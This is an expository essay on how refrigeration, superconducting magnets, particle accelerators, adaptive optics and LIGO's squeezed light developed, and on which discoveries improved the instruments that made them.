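Soviet physicists had already worked out the theory of type II superconductors, but nobody connected it with niobium-tin, so it played no part in that discovery. Berlincourt, who took part in the work on niobium-titanium, writes in *Niobium-Titanium* (2011) that the theory did help there. In April 1961 both his team and Bell Laboratories found that the alloy carried disappointingly little current in a magnetic field. Berlincourt and his colleague Richard Hake then tested the theory on many alloys in pulsed fields of up to 16 tesla. Niobium-titanium stayed superconducting up to 14.5 tesla, higher than any of the others, which suggested that the low current was due to how they had prepared the metal. They deformed it severely while cold, which raised the current thirtyfold, and reported the result in April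 1962. Niobium-titanium became the standard material because it is ductile and easy to draw into wire, although it is inferior to niobium-tin in almost every other way.

Magnets wound from early wires and tapes were still unreliable. The magnetic tubes could shift suddenly and heat a spot until it stopped superconducting, and the heat then spread. Manufacturers largely solved this problem by embedding many very fine superconducting filaments in copper, which briefly carries the current while the spot cools.

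### The Tevatron and the Large Hadron Collider

Accelerator builders wanted strong magnets because a stronger field can keep faster particles in a ring of the same size. Iron magnets are limited to about 2 tesla. The Tevatron at Fermilab near Chicago, which started in 1983, was the first fully superconducting accelerator. Its 990 main magnets had a bending field of 4.4 tesla, according to Lebrun's *Cryogenics and the use of superfluid helium in high-energy particle accelerators* (2025). Helium close to its normal boiling point cooled the magnets' niobium-titanium coils.

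In 1984, CERN's planners wanted magnets for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) with about twice the field of existing ones. They could use niobium-tin at 4.5 kelvin or keep niobium-titanium and cool it below 2 kelvin. They chose niobium-titanium. In a field of 4 tesla, the LHC's conductor can carry about 1,200 amperes per square millimetre at 5 kelvin but about 5,000 at 1.9 kelvin (Felcini, 2026, *Special Applications of Superconducting Magnets*). The collider's 1,232 bending magnets operate at 8.3 tesla and 1.9 kelvin.

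Below about 2.2 kelvin, liquid helium becomes a *superfluid*, which flows with almost no friction and conducts heat about a thousand times better than copper. The Leiden team saw this change without recognizing it on the day they discovered superconductivity, when the helium suddenly stopped boiling. Pyotr Kapitza in Moscow, and John Allen and Donald Misener in Cambridge, discovered the nearly frictionless flow in 1938.

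In the LHC, static superfluid helium surrounds the coils and seeps into the windings. It passes their heat to a pipe in which more superfluid helium evaporates at low pressure. The plant makes this colder helium from liquid at 4.5 kelvin. According to *Cooling with Superfluid Helium* (2015), outgoing vapour first cools the incoming liquid to 2.2 kelvin in several hundred small heat exchangers around the ring. The plant then expands the liquid through a valve, much as Kamerlingh Onnes expanded gas in 1908.

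The delays between finding and use were long:

| Finding | First large accelerator to use it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Superconductivity, 1911 | Tevatron, 1983 | 72 years |
| Frictionless flow of helium, 1938 | CEBAF (Virginia), 1995 | 57 years |
| High-current niobium-titanium, 1962 | Tevatron, 1983 | 21 years |
| Niobium-tin in strong fields, 1960 | LHC upgrade, under way in 2026 | at least 66 years |

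Physicists lacked a suitable material for most of the 72 years. Once they had one, engineers took about two decades to build a whole accelerator with it.

The accelerators also improved refrigeration, though mainly by creating demand. The cooling capacity of CERN's helium refrigerators rose from 400 watts in the 1970s to 18 kilowatts in the 1990s. An ideal machine needs about 66 watts of power to remove one watt of heat at 4.5 kelvin, and the LHC's new plants needed roughly 235. Lebrun credits their efficiency partly to a contract that counted ten years of running costs along with the purchase price.

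### Below one kelvin

Pumping on ordinary liquid helium stops being useful at about 1 kelvin, because hardly any vapour is left to pump away. In 1926 William Giauque and Peter Debye independently proposed using magnetism instead. Some salts contain atoms that act as tiny magnets and normally point in random directions. Magnetic cooling works in four steps:

1. Liquid helium cools the salt to between 1 and 2 kelvin.
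2. The experimenter switches on a magnetic field. The atoms line up and give off heat, which the helium carries away.
3. The experimenter breaks the thermal contact between the salt and the helium.
4. The experimenter slowly lowers the field. The atoms fall back into disorder, which takes energy from the vibrations of the crystal and cools it.

The disorder depends only on the ratio of field to temperature, so ideally

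T₂ = T₁ × B₂/B₁.

Halving the field halves the temperature, until the atoms' effects on one another become important. In 1933 Giauque and Duncan MacDougall cooled gadolinium sulphate from about 1.5 to 0.25 kelvin, starting with a field of 0.8 tesla. Other salts later reached a few thousandths of a kelvin (millikelvins).

Magnetic cooling depended on earlier low-temperature research for liquid helium and for the knowledge that atoms in the salts it used remain disordered at helium temperatures. Kamerlingh Onnes had found evidence of this disorder in gadolinium sulphate in 1914. Magnetic cooling did not require superconductivity, since Giauque's magnet was an ordinary copper coil.

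A *dilution refrigerator* can run for months, whereas a salt warms up after each run. It uses helium-3, a rare, lighter form of helium that laboratories obtained mostly from the decay of tritium made for nuclear weapons. When a mixture of helium-3 and ordinary helium-4 is cold enough, it separates into two layers. Nearly pure helium-3 floats on a layer that is mostly helium-4 but contains about 6.6 per cent helium-3, even at absolute zero.

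Fermilab's *Dilution Refrigerators for Quantum Science* (2021) gives the temperatures in a modern machine. A mechanical cooler takes the upper stages to 50 and then 4 kelvin. Helium-3 liquefies on its way down, passes a vessel called the still at about 1 kelvin and a plate at 0.1 kelvin, and enters the mixing chamber at about 0.01 kelvin. There it crosses from the upper layer into the lower one. This absorbs heat, much as evaporation does. The dissolved helium-3 then flows up to the still, where it evaporates far more readily than helium-4, and a pump sends it round again. With ideal heat exchangers, the cooling power in watts is about

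Q = 84 n T²,

where n is the flow of helium-3 in moles per second. At 10 millikelvin, a flow of a thousandth of a mole per second removes about 8 microwatts, which is tiny but enough for many experiments and for small quantum computers. The first machines, in the 1960s, reached 220, then 80 and then 25 millikelvin.

The dilution refrigerator is one of the clearest examples in the history of refrigeration of a discovery that depended on cooling and led directly to better cooling. Heinz London suggested in 1951 that diluting helium-3 with helium-4 would produce cold, but engineers could not have designed the mixing chamber without knowing that the two liquids separate at very low temperatures. G. K. Walters and William Fairbank discovered this separation in 1956, and only people who could already make and measure such temperatures could have found it.

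Physicists now combine the two methods with superconducting magnets. The nuclei of copper atoms are also tiny magnets, but they are more than a thousand times weaker than those in the salts, so they need a stronger field and a lower starting temperature. A dilution refrigerator cools the copper to about 10 millikelvin in a field of several tesla, and lowering the field then cools it below 0.1 millikelvin. Physicists at Oxford first cooled copper nuclei in 1956 with a conventional magnet, but superconducting magnets make it much easier to hold a strong field for the days that precooling can take.

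### Newer magnets

CERN is replacing some of the LHC's niobium-titanium focusing magnets with niobium-tin ones. The new magnets reached 11.3 tesla at about 16,000 amperes in July 2026, according to Dexter (2026), in *Большой адронный коллайдер мощно прокачали*. CERN has since announced that the ones it built itself are ready to install. Amir (2026), in *The Large Hadron Collider is being taken apart to fit magnets*, reports that one coil in ten still fails inspection. Magnets of this kind have never run in an accelerator, although Felcini describes a small medical cyclotron that already uses niobium-tin, at 8.5 tesla.

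High-temperature superconductors, ceramics first discovered in 1986, stay superconducting in still stronger fields and at much higher temperatures. They are even harder to make into wire, and in 2011 Berlincourt still called their ability to carry current very disappointing. The LHC already used them in the leads that bring current to its magnets. In July 2026, a large coil made from them for a Chinese fusion experiment passed its full tests, as Li and Tao (2026) report in *China completes world's largest fusion magnet, clearing key hurdle for 'artificial sun'*.

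Some of these magnets may not need helium. Felcini describes a design for a medical accelerator in which high-temperature superconducting coils, cooled to 65–70 kelvin by liquid nitrogen, replace the copper coils in an iron magnet. Power consumption would fall from about 127 kilowatts to 22, but the field would be only 1.65 tesla. Even high-temperature superconductors have to be much colder to produce the strongest fields.

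## Particle accelerators

Accelerator builders overcame several other limits before they needed superconducting magnets. An accelerator speeds up charged particles with electric fields and usually steers them with magnets. Physicists want high energies because a collision can turn energy into new particles, and heavier particles take more energy to make. They measure this energy in *electronvolts*. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a voltage of one volt. A million electronvolts is an MeV, a billion is a GeV and a trillion is a TeV. The mass of a proton is equivalent to 0.938 GeV.

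### Voltage, timing and focusing

The earliest accelerators pushed each particle once through a single high voltage, and the apparatus sparked at a few million volts. Pushing particles many times with a lower voltage avoided this. *Radio frequency for particle accelerators* (2012) cites Gustaf Ising's proposal of 1924 and Rolf Wideröe's paper of 1928, which described a working version. Wideröe's particles travelled in a straight line, so high energies would have needed a very long machine. Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley used a magnet to bend the path into a spiral, and called the result a *cyclotron*.

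A particle of charge q and mass m in a magnetic field B goes round f times a second, where

f = qB/(2πm).

In a magnetic field, a faster proton moves in a wider circle and takes the same time to complete it, so a voltage that alternates at one fixed frequency can push it on every half-turn. In January 1931, Lawrence and Stanley Livingston accelerated hydrogen ions to 80,000 electronvolts using less than 2,000 volts.

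The formula fails near the speed of light, where extra energy raises a particle's momentum much more than its speed. A 20 MeV proton already takes about 2 per cent longer to go round than a slow one. After enough turns, it reaches the gap when the voltage pushes it the wrong way. *Collider Experiment* points out that the cyclotron was useless for electrons, which are so light that this happens almost at once.

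Vladimir Veksler in Moscow in 1944 and Edwin McMillan in Berkeley in 1945 independently found the solution, *phase stability*. Suppose a bunch of protons crosses the gap while the voltage is falling. A proton with slightly too much energy takes longer to go round, so it arrives late and gets a smaller push, while one with too little energy arrives early and gets a larger push. These corrections keep the bunch together, even if the operator slowly changes the frequency or the magnetic field. In a *synchrotron*, the field rises in step with the particles' momentum, which keeps them on one circle, so the magnets need to cover only a narrow ring rather than a whole disc.

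The size of the ring follows from

p = eBρ,

where p is the momentum, e the charge of a proton and ρ the radius of the bend. For fast particles, this gives an energy in GeV of about 0.3 times the field in tesla times the radius in metres. Shiltsev and Zimmermann (2020), in *Modern and Future Colliders*, give 8.33 tesla and 2,800 metres for the LHC, and 0.3 × 8.33 × 2,800 comes to about 7,000 GeV, its design energy. The radius fits too. The LHC's 1,232 bending magnets, each 14.3 metres long, add up to 17.6 kilometres, the circumference of a circle with a radius of 2.8 kilometres. The other 9 kilometres of the ring hold focusing magnets, detectors and other equipment.

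Particles also drift sideways, and the early synchrotrons pulled them back only weakly. So the Cosmotron at Brookhaven, near New York, which started up in 1953 and reached 3.3 GeV, needed an opening of 20 by 60 centimetres all the way round, according to *Warm Magnets* (2021). Filling such a wide space with a magnetic field takes a lot of iron and power, and a bigger ring of the same design would have cost far too much.

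A magnet that squeezes a beam horizontally must spread it vertically, which seemed to rule out much stronger focusing. In 1952 Ernest Courant, Livingston and Hartland Snyder at Brookhaven showed that alternating the two kinds of magnet focuses the beam in both directions. Magnets do this in the same way as glass lenses. A converging lens of focal length f and a diverging lens of focal length −f, a distance d apart, have a combined power of

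1/F = d/f²,

which is positive whichever lens comes first. The particles are always farther from the axis in the converging lens, so the push inwards is stronger than the push outwards. This *strong focusing* shrank beams by nearly a factor of ten, and vacuum chambers could now be a few centimetres across, as *Future Colliders Symposium in Hong Kong* (2016) notes. CERN's Proton Synchrotron used it to reach about 25 GeV in 1959.

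The Brookhaven group discovered strong focusing while trying to improve the Cosmotron's magnets, so experience with accelerators did help. But Nicholas Christofilos had already discovered it in Athens, where he worked for a lift company and had no accelerator. *Combined-function optics for circular high-energy hadron colliders* (2021) cites his unpublished manuscript of 1950. Phase stability and strong focusing both follow from laws of motion and electromagnetism that physicists had known for decades, so neither required a finding made with an accelerator.

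### Colliding beams

When a fast proton hits a stationary one, momentum has to be conserved, so most of the energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy left for making new particles is

E_available = √(2m²c⁴ + 2Emc²),

where E is the energy of the moving proton and mc² is 0.938 GeV. A 1 TeV proton provides only about 43 GeV. If two such protons meet head-on, the total momentum is zero and the full 2 TeV is available. A machine with a stationary target would need a beam of about 2,100 TeV to do the same.

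In *Hadron Colliders, the Top Quark, and the Higgs Sector*, Quigg calculates the size of ring needed to reach a collision energy of 6 TeV. With a stationary target, a ring of 2-tesla magnets would need a radius of about 33,000 kilometres, five times that of the Earth. With two colliding beams, a ring of 5-tesla magnets needs a radius of only 2 kilometres.

Wideröe applied for a patent on colliding beams in 1943. Groups at Stanford, Novosibirsk and Frascati, near Rome, built the first colliders about 20 years later. The main difficulty was that a beam is mostly empty space, so two beams usually pass through each other without a collision. The rate depends on the *luminosity*,

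L = f N₁N₂/(4πσₓσᵧ),

where two bunches of N₁ and N₂ particles meet f times a second and σₓ and σᵧ are the width and height of the beams. Multiplying L by the *cross-section* of a reaction, which is the effective target area, gives the number of events per second. At a luminosity of 10³⁴ per square centimetre per second, the LHC makes about 5 million Higgs bosons in a year of running. At the 10²⁵ of the Frascati collider, it would make one every 200 years.

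### Antimatter as a component

Few particles are useful in a beam, because they must have an electric charge and last long enough to accelerate. Physicists knew eight particles by 1945, according to *Bruno Touschek in Glasgow. The making of a theoretical physicist* (2020). Nearly all of the hundreds they have found since then decay too quickly. Colliders have used only electrons, protons, atomic nuclei and two antiparticles, the positron and the antiproton.

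Carl Anderson discovered the positron in California in 1932 while photographing cosmic ray tracks in a cloud chamber. One track curved the wrong way for an electron in the chamber's magnetic field. The particle lost energy as it crossed a lead plate and curved more tightly afterwards, which showed the direction it had travelled. It had about the mass of an electron but a positive charge.

An antiparticle has the same mass as its ordinary partner and the opposite charge, so the same magnets can steer both around one ring in opposite directions. Bruno Touschek's group at Frascati used this in AdA, the first electron–positron collider, which was only 4.1 metres in circumference and had beams of 0.25 GeV. The loop was indirect, because the discovery that improved accelerators, that of the positron, was made with a cloud chamber.

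Physicists needed an accelerator to make antiprotons. A collision between two protons can make an antiproton only if it also makes another proton, so the available energy must be at least 4mc², the rest energy of four protons. If the target is stationary, the beam proton needs a total energy of at least 7mc². Its rest energy accounts for mc² of this, so the accelerator has to supply the other 6mc², or 5.6 GeV. Berkeley's Bevatron supplied 6.2 GeV.

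In 1955 Owen Chamberlain, Emilio Segrè, Clyde Wiegand and Thomas Ypsilantis found antiprotons at the Bevatron. They used magnets to select negative particles of one momentum and timed them over about 12 metres. Pions, which are lighter, took 40 billionths of a second and antiprotons took 51. The beam contained tens of thousands of pions for every antiproton.

Antiprotons leave a target in many directions and at many speeds, so few of them fit into a ring. Magnets cannot solve this, because squeezing a beam into a smaller space makes its directions more varied. Simon van der Meer of CERN thought of a remedy, *stochastic cooling*, in 1968 and published it in 1972. A sensor measures the average position of a small group of particles, and the signal cuts across the ring to an electrode that pushes the whole group back by that amount.

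Two particles are enough to show why this works. Suppose one is 3 millimetres to the right of the centre and the other 1 millimetre to the left. Their average is 1 millimetre to the right. Moving both of them 1 millimetre left puts them 2 millimetres out on either side, and the mean of their squared distances falls from 5 to 4. For a group of n particles, one correction reduces the mean square σ², on average, to

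σ²(1 − 1/n).

The particles circle at slightly different rates, so the groups mix and the next correction acts on a different group. Faster electronics can pick out smaller groups. For N particles and electronics of bandwidth W, the ideal cooling time is N/(2W), or 50 seconds for 10¹¹ particles and a bandwidth of one gigahertz. Amplifier noise and incomplete mixing make real systems slower.

In 1976 Carlo Rubbia, David Cline and Peter McIntyre proposed turning an existing accelerator into a proton–antiproton collider to look for the W and Z, the particles thought to carry the weak nuclear force. The plan called for about 10¹¹ antiprotons a day, according to Shiltsev's *Accelerator Science and Technology Breakthroughs, Achievements and Lessons from the Tevatron* (2011). Nobody had direct evidence that an antiproton lasted even a thousandth of a second until 1978, when CERN kept a few hundred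 circulating in a test ring for more than three days.

CERN's Super Proton Synchrotron originally sent 400 GeV protons into stationary targets, which left only 27 GeV for making new particles. That was too little to produce the W and Z, whose masses turned out to be about 80 and 91 GeV. CERN converted the machine into a collider that reached 546 GeV, later raised to 630. Quigg estimates that a single quark carries roughly a sixth of a proton's momentum, so a typical collision between a quark and an antiquark had about 91 GeV at the initial energy. Holmes and Shiltsev (2013), in *The Legacy of the Tevatron in the Area of Accelerator Science*, date the first collisions to 1981 and the discovery of both particles to 1983.

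Physicists discovered the antiproton with one accelerator and then used antiprotons in another, so the science directly improved the instrument. They needed antiprotons for a single-ring collider, but they could have found the W and Z particles without them. Protons can also collide with protons in two rings, as CERN showed in 1971. Brookhaven was building a larger two-ring proton collider until the United States stopped the project in 1983, and an electron–positron collider at CERN was making Z particles by 1989. Using antiprotons probably brought the discovery of the W and Z forward by several years.

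Fermilab then did the same with the Tevatron. Near the end of the Tevatron's run, the laboratory used about 40,000 protons for each antiproton it collected, according to Holmes and Shiltsev. Shiltsev reports that it ran 25 separate cooling systems and made about 10¹⁶ antiprotons in total. Their combined mass was only 17 nanograms, but they made up more than 90 per cent of all the antiprotons anyone had produced.

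The scarcity of antiprotons is why the LHC uses two beams of protons. One full beam holds about 3 × 10¹⁴ protons, and Fermilab would have needed about 50 days to collect that many antiprotons. However, sensitive beam monitors that came out of the cooling work went into the LHC.

### Synchrotron radiation

Charged particles give off light when a magnet bends their path. On each turn of a ring, an electron loses about

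0.089 E⁴/ρ MeV,

with E in GeV and ρ in metres. Doubling the energy therefore multiplies the loss by 16. LEP, the electron–positron collider that occupied the LHC's tunnel until 2000, had beams of up to 104.5 GeV and a bending radius of 3.1 kilometres. Its electrons lost 3.4 GeV per turn, and the accelerating system had to replace about 23 megawatts. A proton of the same energy loses about ten trillion times less, so the same tunnel could later hold 7 TeV protons.

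The radiation also helps the builders of electron rings by cooling the beam. An electron loses momentum in whatever direction it is moving, but the accelerating system restores only the forward part, so its sideways motion gradually decreases. Positron beams cool in the same way, but antiprotons radiate too weakly, so they needed van der Meer's method.

Physicists had predicted synchrotron radiation long before 1947, when staff at General Electric saw it coming from a small synchrotron with a glass tube. It is intense, forms a narrow beam and can extend to X-rays, which makes it useful for finding out how atoms are arranged in a material or a protein. Scientists at first used light from machines built for particle physics and later had rings built for the purpose. Many of these rings contain *undulators*, rows of short magnets with alternating poles that make the electrons wiggle and emit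 brighter light. Shiltsev and Zimmermann list five years between 1997 and 2012 in which Nobel prizes went to work in chemistry and biology that relied on such light. This work was a valuable by-product rather than part of an instrument loop, because knowing the shape of a protein does not help anyone build a synchrotron.

### Discoveries that improved no accelerator

The best-known discoveries made with accelerators have not improved them. In the late 1960s, experiments at Stanford found evidence of quarks inside protons, but quarks never occur alone, so nobody can make a beam of them. The W, Z and Higgs particles decay almost instantly. CERN credits the LHC with discovering more than 85 *hadrons*, particles made of quarks, but none of these has become a component of an accelerator.

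In lectures in 1996, Quigg named six advances that had made very high energies possible: colliding beams, strong focusing, superconducting magnets, better vacuum, large-scale refrigeration and intense sources of antiprotons. Only the antiproton sources used a particle discovered with an accelerator. Better vacuum mattered because a beam stored for 20 hours travels about 20 billion kilometres and must hardly ever hit an air molecule.

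Quigg left out radio technology, which supplies an accelerator's power. The brothers Russell and Sigurd Varian described a new high-frequency tube, the *klystron*, in 1939, and 36 large klystrons powered LEP's superconducting cavities. Klystrons descend from the discharge tubes that physicists had studied with vacuum pumps, so accelerators benefited from an older loop that began with the vacuum pump.

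Many gains came from running a machine and fixing its weak points. Shiltsev counts about 32 major improvements to the Tevatron between 2001 and 2011. Each raised the peak luminosity by about 13 per cent on average, and together they raised it about 54-fold. This kind of learning from an instrument produces knowledge of the machine and its beams rather than of the particles it was built to study.

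The discovery of quarks affected how proton colliders are planned. Each quark carries only part of a proton's momentum, so designers need measurements of how quarks share it to decide how much energy and luminosity a collider should have. These measurements help designers choose the right machine, but they do not make particles easier to accelerate.

### The next machines

CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade that, from 2030, should raise its luminosity to as much as ten times the original design value. The energy will stay about the same. New niobium-tin focusing magnets, with a stronger field and wider opening, will squeeze the beams more tightly just before they collide. CERN's *The disconnection of the LHC has begun* says the first of these magnets should reach the tunnel at the start of 2029. American laboratories are making ten more magnet assemblies, including two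 spares, and seven had arrived by CERN's October update.

The leading candidate to follow the LHC is an electron–positron collider in a 91-kilometre ring. *Report on the Advanced Linear Collider Study Group (ALEGRO) Workshop 2026* (Verra, Cros and Muggli, 2026) states that Europe's strategy review strongly recommended it and that a final decision is due in 2028. The collider would need a very intense source of positrons. CERN's *Positrons pass test for the Future Circular Collider* describes a successful trial in Switzerland, in which electrons struck tungsten to produce positrons, which were then captured by a high-temperature superconducting magnet with a field of about 15 tesla.

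Plasma accelerators could be much shorter than those using metal cavities, which have reached about 100 million volts per metre. In a *plasma*, a gas whose atoms have been split into electrons and ions, a laser pulse or a bunch of particles pushes the electrons aside and leaves a wake with a far stronger electric field. *Searches for electroweak states at future plasma wakefield colliders* (2025) cites a gain of about 6 GeV in 40 centimetres at Stanford, or about 15 billion volts per metre. Verra and colleagues add that electron beams from plasma are now good enough to drive *free-electron lasers*, which produce laser light from electrons in undulators. Linking many plasma stages without degrading the beam remains a major problem.

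Positrons are also a problem, because the wake in the plasma attracts electrons towards its centre but tends to drive positrons out. *Searches for electroweak singlets at future plasma wakefield colliders* (2026) says that nobody has an efficient way to accelerate positrons in plasma. The most advanced collider design, according to the *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), would use plasma only for the electrons, which would reach 375 GeV and collide with 42 GeV positrons from a conventional accelerator. The available energy would be 2√(375 × 42), or about 250 GeV. Other designers are considering colliders without positrons.

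The muon, which physicists discovered in cosmic rays in the 1930s, may be the next particle to become part of an accelerator. It is about 200 times as heavy as an electron and radiates nearly two billion times less at the same energy, so a small ring could accelerate it to several TeV. A muon at rest lasts only 2.2 microseconds on average, but at 5 TeV relativity extends this to about a tenth of a second, long enough for some 2,700 turns of the 11.4-kilometre ring that Palmer, Schulte and Shiltsev (2026) describe in *Muon Collider*.

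Stochastic cooling would take far too long for muons. Designers plan instead to pass them through a light material, where they lose momentum in every direction, and then restore only the forward momentum, much as an electron ring does. The MICE experiment has demonstrated the principle. But *Input to the SCAC Facilities Subcommittee from the U.S. Muon Collider Collaboration* (2026) still calls cooling the biggest risk to the collider's luminosity, because a real collider would need many such stages working together.

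Palmer and colleagues see no fundamental technological barrier to a muon collider and hope for one around the middle of the century. Gourlay, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Report of the National Lab Accelerator Study Group for a Muon Collider*, are more cautious. They agree that no known physical principle forbids one, but point out that nobody has demonstrated the complete sequence from making muons to colliding them. They do not expect substantial US funding soon, because the national programme is committed to the LHC upgrade and a large neutrino experiment.

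## Telescopes and gravitational-wave detectors

Astronomers can only observe what they discover, from very far away, and few of their discoveries have helped them build better telescopes. Accelerator physicists, by contrast, can make antiprotons and use them in the next machine.

### Why wider mirrors stopped giving sharper images

A mirror has the same diffraction limit as a lens, 1.22 λ/D. For a 10-metre mirror and visible light of 500 nanometres, this is

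1.22 × (5 × 10⁻⁷)/10 = 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ radians,

or about 0.013 arcseconds. But air blurs the image. At the best sites the blur is about 50 times larger than this limit, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992), which makes it roughly 0.6 arcseconds. Fraunhofer's 24-centimetre Dorpat lens had a diffraction limit of 0.57. An uncorrected 10-metre telescope collects nearly 1,700 times as much light as that lens but shows no finer detail.

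The blur arises because warm and cool pockets of air slow light by slightly different amounts. A flat wave from a star reaches the ground crumpled, and the crumples change within milliseconds. In 1966 David Fried defined a length, r₀, as the width of the largest opening over which the wave is still nearly flat, with a typical error below about a sixth of a wavelength. Thompson, in *Adaptive Optics in Astronomy*, gives 5 to 10 centimetres for an average backyard and 20 to 30 for the best mountaintops. In a telescope much wider than r₀, the blur is about

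λ/r₀,

which does not depend on the width of the mirror at all. Fried's length grows with wavelength as λ^1.2, so 20 centimetres in visible light becomes about 1.2 metres in infrared light of 2,200 nanometres.

### Adaptive optics

One way to avoid the blur is to put a telescope in space, at great expense. *Adaptive optics* corrects it on the ground, in four steps:

1. The telescope collects light from a *guide star*, a bright point very close to the target in the sky.
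2. In the *wavefront sensor*, a grid of tiny lenses divides this light, and each lens forms its own image of the star. Where the wave is tilted, the image shifts sideways.
3. A computer combines the shifts to work out the shape of the whole wave.
4. Small actuators push and pull a thin *deformable mirror* until its shape cancels the errors. They need to move it by only a few thousandths of a millimetre.

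The system has to repeat this correction every few milliseconds. In visible light, a 10-metre mirror covers about 2,500 patches of air, each 20 centimetres wide and needing its own correction. In the infrared, the mirror needs only about 70 corrections, so astronomers started there. By 1994 the European Southern Observatory's 3.6-metre telescope in Chile had produced infrared images, sharpened further by computer, with a resolution of 0.15 arcseconds. This is what the diffraction formula gives for a mirror of that size.

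The American astronomer Horace Babcock proposed adaptive optics in 1953, and Vladimir Linnik proposed it independently in the Soviet Union in 1957, but nobody could build it yet. The US military built the first fully operational system, on Maui in Hawaii, to photograph Soviet satellites. It used sunlight reflected off the satellite instead of a guide star.

Astronomers had no such help. The guide star must be bright, because each patch of the mirror receives very little light in three milliseconds. It must also be within a few arcseconds of the target, or its light will pass through different air from the target's. Thompson estimates that less than 0.1 per cent of the sky meets both conditions in visible light.

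### An artificial star made of sodium

In 1981 Julius Feinleib suggested, in a secret proposal to the US defence research agency DARPA, that a laser could make a guide star anywhere in the sky. Air molecules 4 to 10 kilometres up would scatter some of its light back. But light from a nearby point spreads out in a cone on its way to the mirror, while light from a real star arrives in a parallel beam. If the laser spot is at height H, the cone at height h is only

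1 − h/H

times as wide as the mirror. For a spot 10 kilometres up, the cone is half the mirror's width at 5 kilometres, so the sensor misses much of the air that blurs the real image. For a spot at 90 kilometres, it is 94 per cent of the width.

Will Happer proposed the higher spot in 1982, also in secret. Meteors leave a thin layer of sodium atoms 90 to 100 kilometres up. Sodium strongly absorbs light at 589 nanometres, the wavelength of Fraunhofer's line D, and re-emits it about 16 billionths of a second later. A laser tuned to this wavelength makes a spot more than 10,000 times brighter than it would by scattering off air molecules at that height.

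Astronomers cannot use a laser guide star to correct the overall tilt of the wave, because the atmosphere bends the beam one way going up and back again coming down. They still need a natural star for that, but it can be much fainter than the one they would need without the laser.

Military researchers tested the low laser spot in 1983 and the sodium spot in 1984. In February 1989 Robert Fugate's group in New Mexico used a low spot to correct a 1.5-metre telescope continuously, which made its infrared images about ten times sharper. Fugate revealed the work to astronomers in Seattle in May 1991, as Duffner recounts in *Revolutionary Imaging*. By then the French astronomers Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie had independently published the same idea, in 1985, and Thompson's group had tested it. Thompson thought that the release of the military work would bring visible-light systems five to ten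 years sooner. Astronomy therefore gained a great deal from this outside work, but astronomers would probably have developed the technique without it.

The wavelength and the lasers came from atomic physics. One compact design combined two infrared lasers, of 1,064 and 1,320 nanometres, in a crystal that added their frequencies. The result was sodium's yellow light, because 1/1,064 + 1/1,320 is almost exactly 1/589, a coincidence that the American Institute of Physics calls a lucky accident of nature.

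Astronomy supplied Babcock's idea and the discovery of a yellow line in the faint glow of the night sky. Vesto Slipher of Lowell Observatory in Arizona recorded the line in 1929, and others later traced it to sodium. This was a return link, although Slipher's instrument was a spectrograph and the finding concerned the atmosphere. The discovery probably mattered most for the widest telescopes. Charles Primmerman, who worked on the military tests, doubted that any number of low-altitude laser spots could correct an 8-metre mirror in visible light.

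### Measuring a length with light

*Gravitational waves* are ripples in space produced by moving masses, such as two black holes spiralling together. A passing wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it at right angles to that direction. Physicists measure the wave's strength by the *strain*, h = ΔL/L, the change in a length divided by the length. The first wave detected, in September 2015, had a strain of about 10⁻²¹. A strain of that size changes a length of 4 kilometres by 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, less than a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

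LIGO has two gravitational-wave detectors, one at Hanford in Washington State and one at Livingston in Louisiana. Each splits a laser beam and sends the halves down two 4-kilometre arms at right angles. Mirrors send the light back and forth many times before the beams meet again, almost exactly out of step, so that they nearly cancel. If one arm grows longer and the other shorter, the cancellation changes, and so does the amount of light reaching the output sensor.

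Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a sensor receives N photons on average, the actual number varies by about √N, a relative error of 1/√N. This is 0.1 per cent for a million photons and 0.05 per cent for four million, so quadrupling a laser's power halves the relative error. This counting noise is the main limit on LIGO above about 200 hertz (cycles per second), according to *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the introduction to the latest catalogue of detections.

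More power also has a cost, because photons push on the mirrors, and an uneven stream shakes them. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *LIGO operates with quantum noise below the Standard Quantum Limit*, write the total noise power from both effects, without losses, as

S = (h₀²/2)(K + 1/K),

where K rises with the laser's power. The first term comes from the shaking and the second from counting. The sum is smallest when K = 1, and then S = h₀². This minimum, the *standard quantum limit*, depends on the mass of the mirrors, the length of the arms and the frequency. Changing the laser's power cannot beat it.

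### Squeezed light

The formula assumes that photons arrive independently, but physicists can make their arrivals correlated. A light wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the timing of its crests). Quantum theory sets a minimum for the product of their uncertainties, but not for either one alone. Both fluctuate even in darkness, and the counting noise comes from fluctuations that enter the detector through its output. LIGO replaces these by sending *squeezed light* into the output, which has a steadier phase and a less steady amplitude. A crystal produces this light by turning single photons into linked pairs.

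Physicists measure squeezing in decibels. A reduction of s decibels divides the noise amplitude by 10^(s/20), so 6 decibels halves it. Without squeezing, halving the noise would take four times the laser power.

Squeezed light with a steadier phase has a less steady amplitude, which shakes the detector's mirrors more and spoils measurements at low frequencies. Since 2023, LIGO has therefore first reflected the squeezed light from a 300-metre *filter cavity*, a pair of mirrors that gives the light a steadier phase at high frequencies and a steadier amplitude at low ones.

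LIGO began regular squeezing in 2019. *Ground Based Gravitational Wave Astronomy in the Asian Region* (2020) gives early gains of 2.7 decibels at Livingston and 2.0 at Hanford, which raised the expected rate of detections by 50 and 40 per cent respectively. The rate depends on the volume of space the detectors can reach, which grows as the cube of the distance. With the filter cavities, the gains reached 5.8 decibels at Livingston and 4.6 at Hanford, and Livingston later reached 6.1. Jia and colleagues found that quantum noise at Livingston fell as much as 3 decibels below the standard quantum limit between 35 and 75 hertz.

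The newest figures come from the observing run that ended in November 2025. Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues (2026) report in *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts of the Fourth Observing Run* that Hanford had at least 4.5 decibels of squeezing near 1,700 hertz for 27 per cent of the run's final part, compared with 4 per cent of its first. Overall sensitivity did not improve as much. Livingston set the sensitivity record in September 2024, when it could have detected a typical merger of two neutron stars 559 million light years away, but neither detector fully regained its earlier sensitivity after a maintenance break in 2025.

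Squeezing explains only part of LIGO's progress. In 2015 the detector's range for neutron-star mergers was about 260 million light years at best, and its record is slightly more than double that. In 2023 squeezing extended the range by 15 to 18 per cent compared with running without it. Engineers also nearly tripled the laser power entering the detector, replaced flawed mirrors and blocked stray light.

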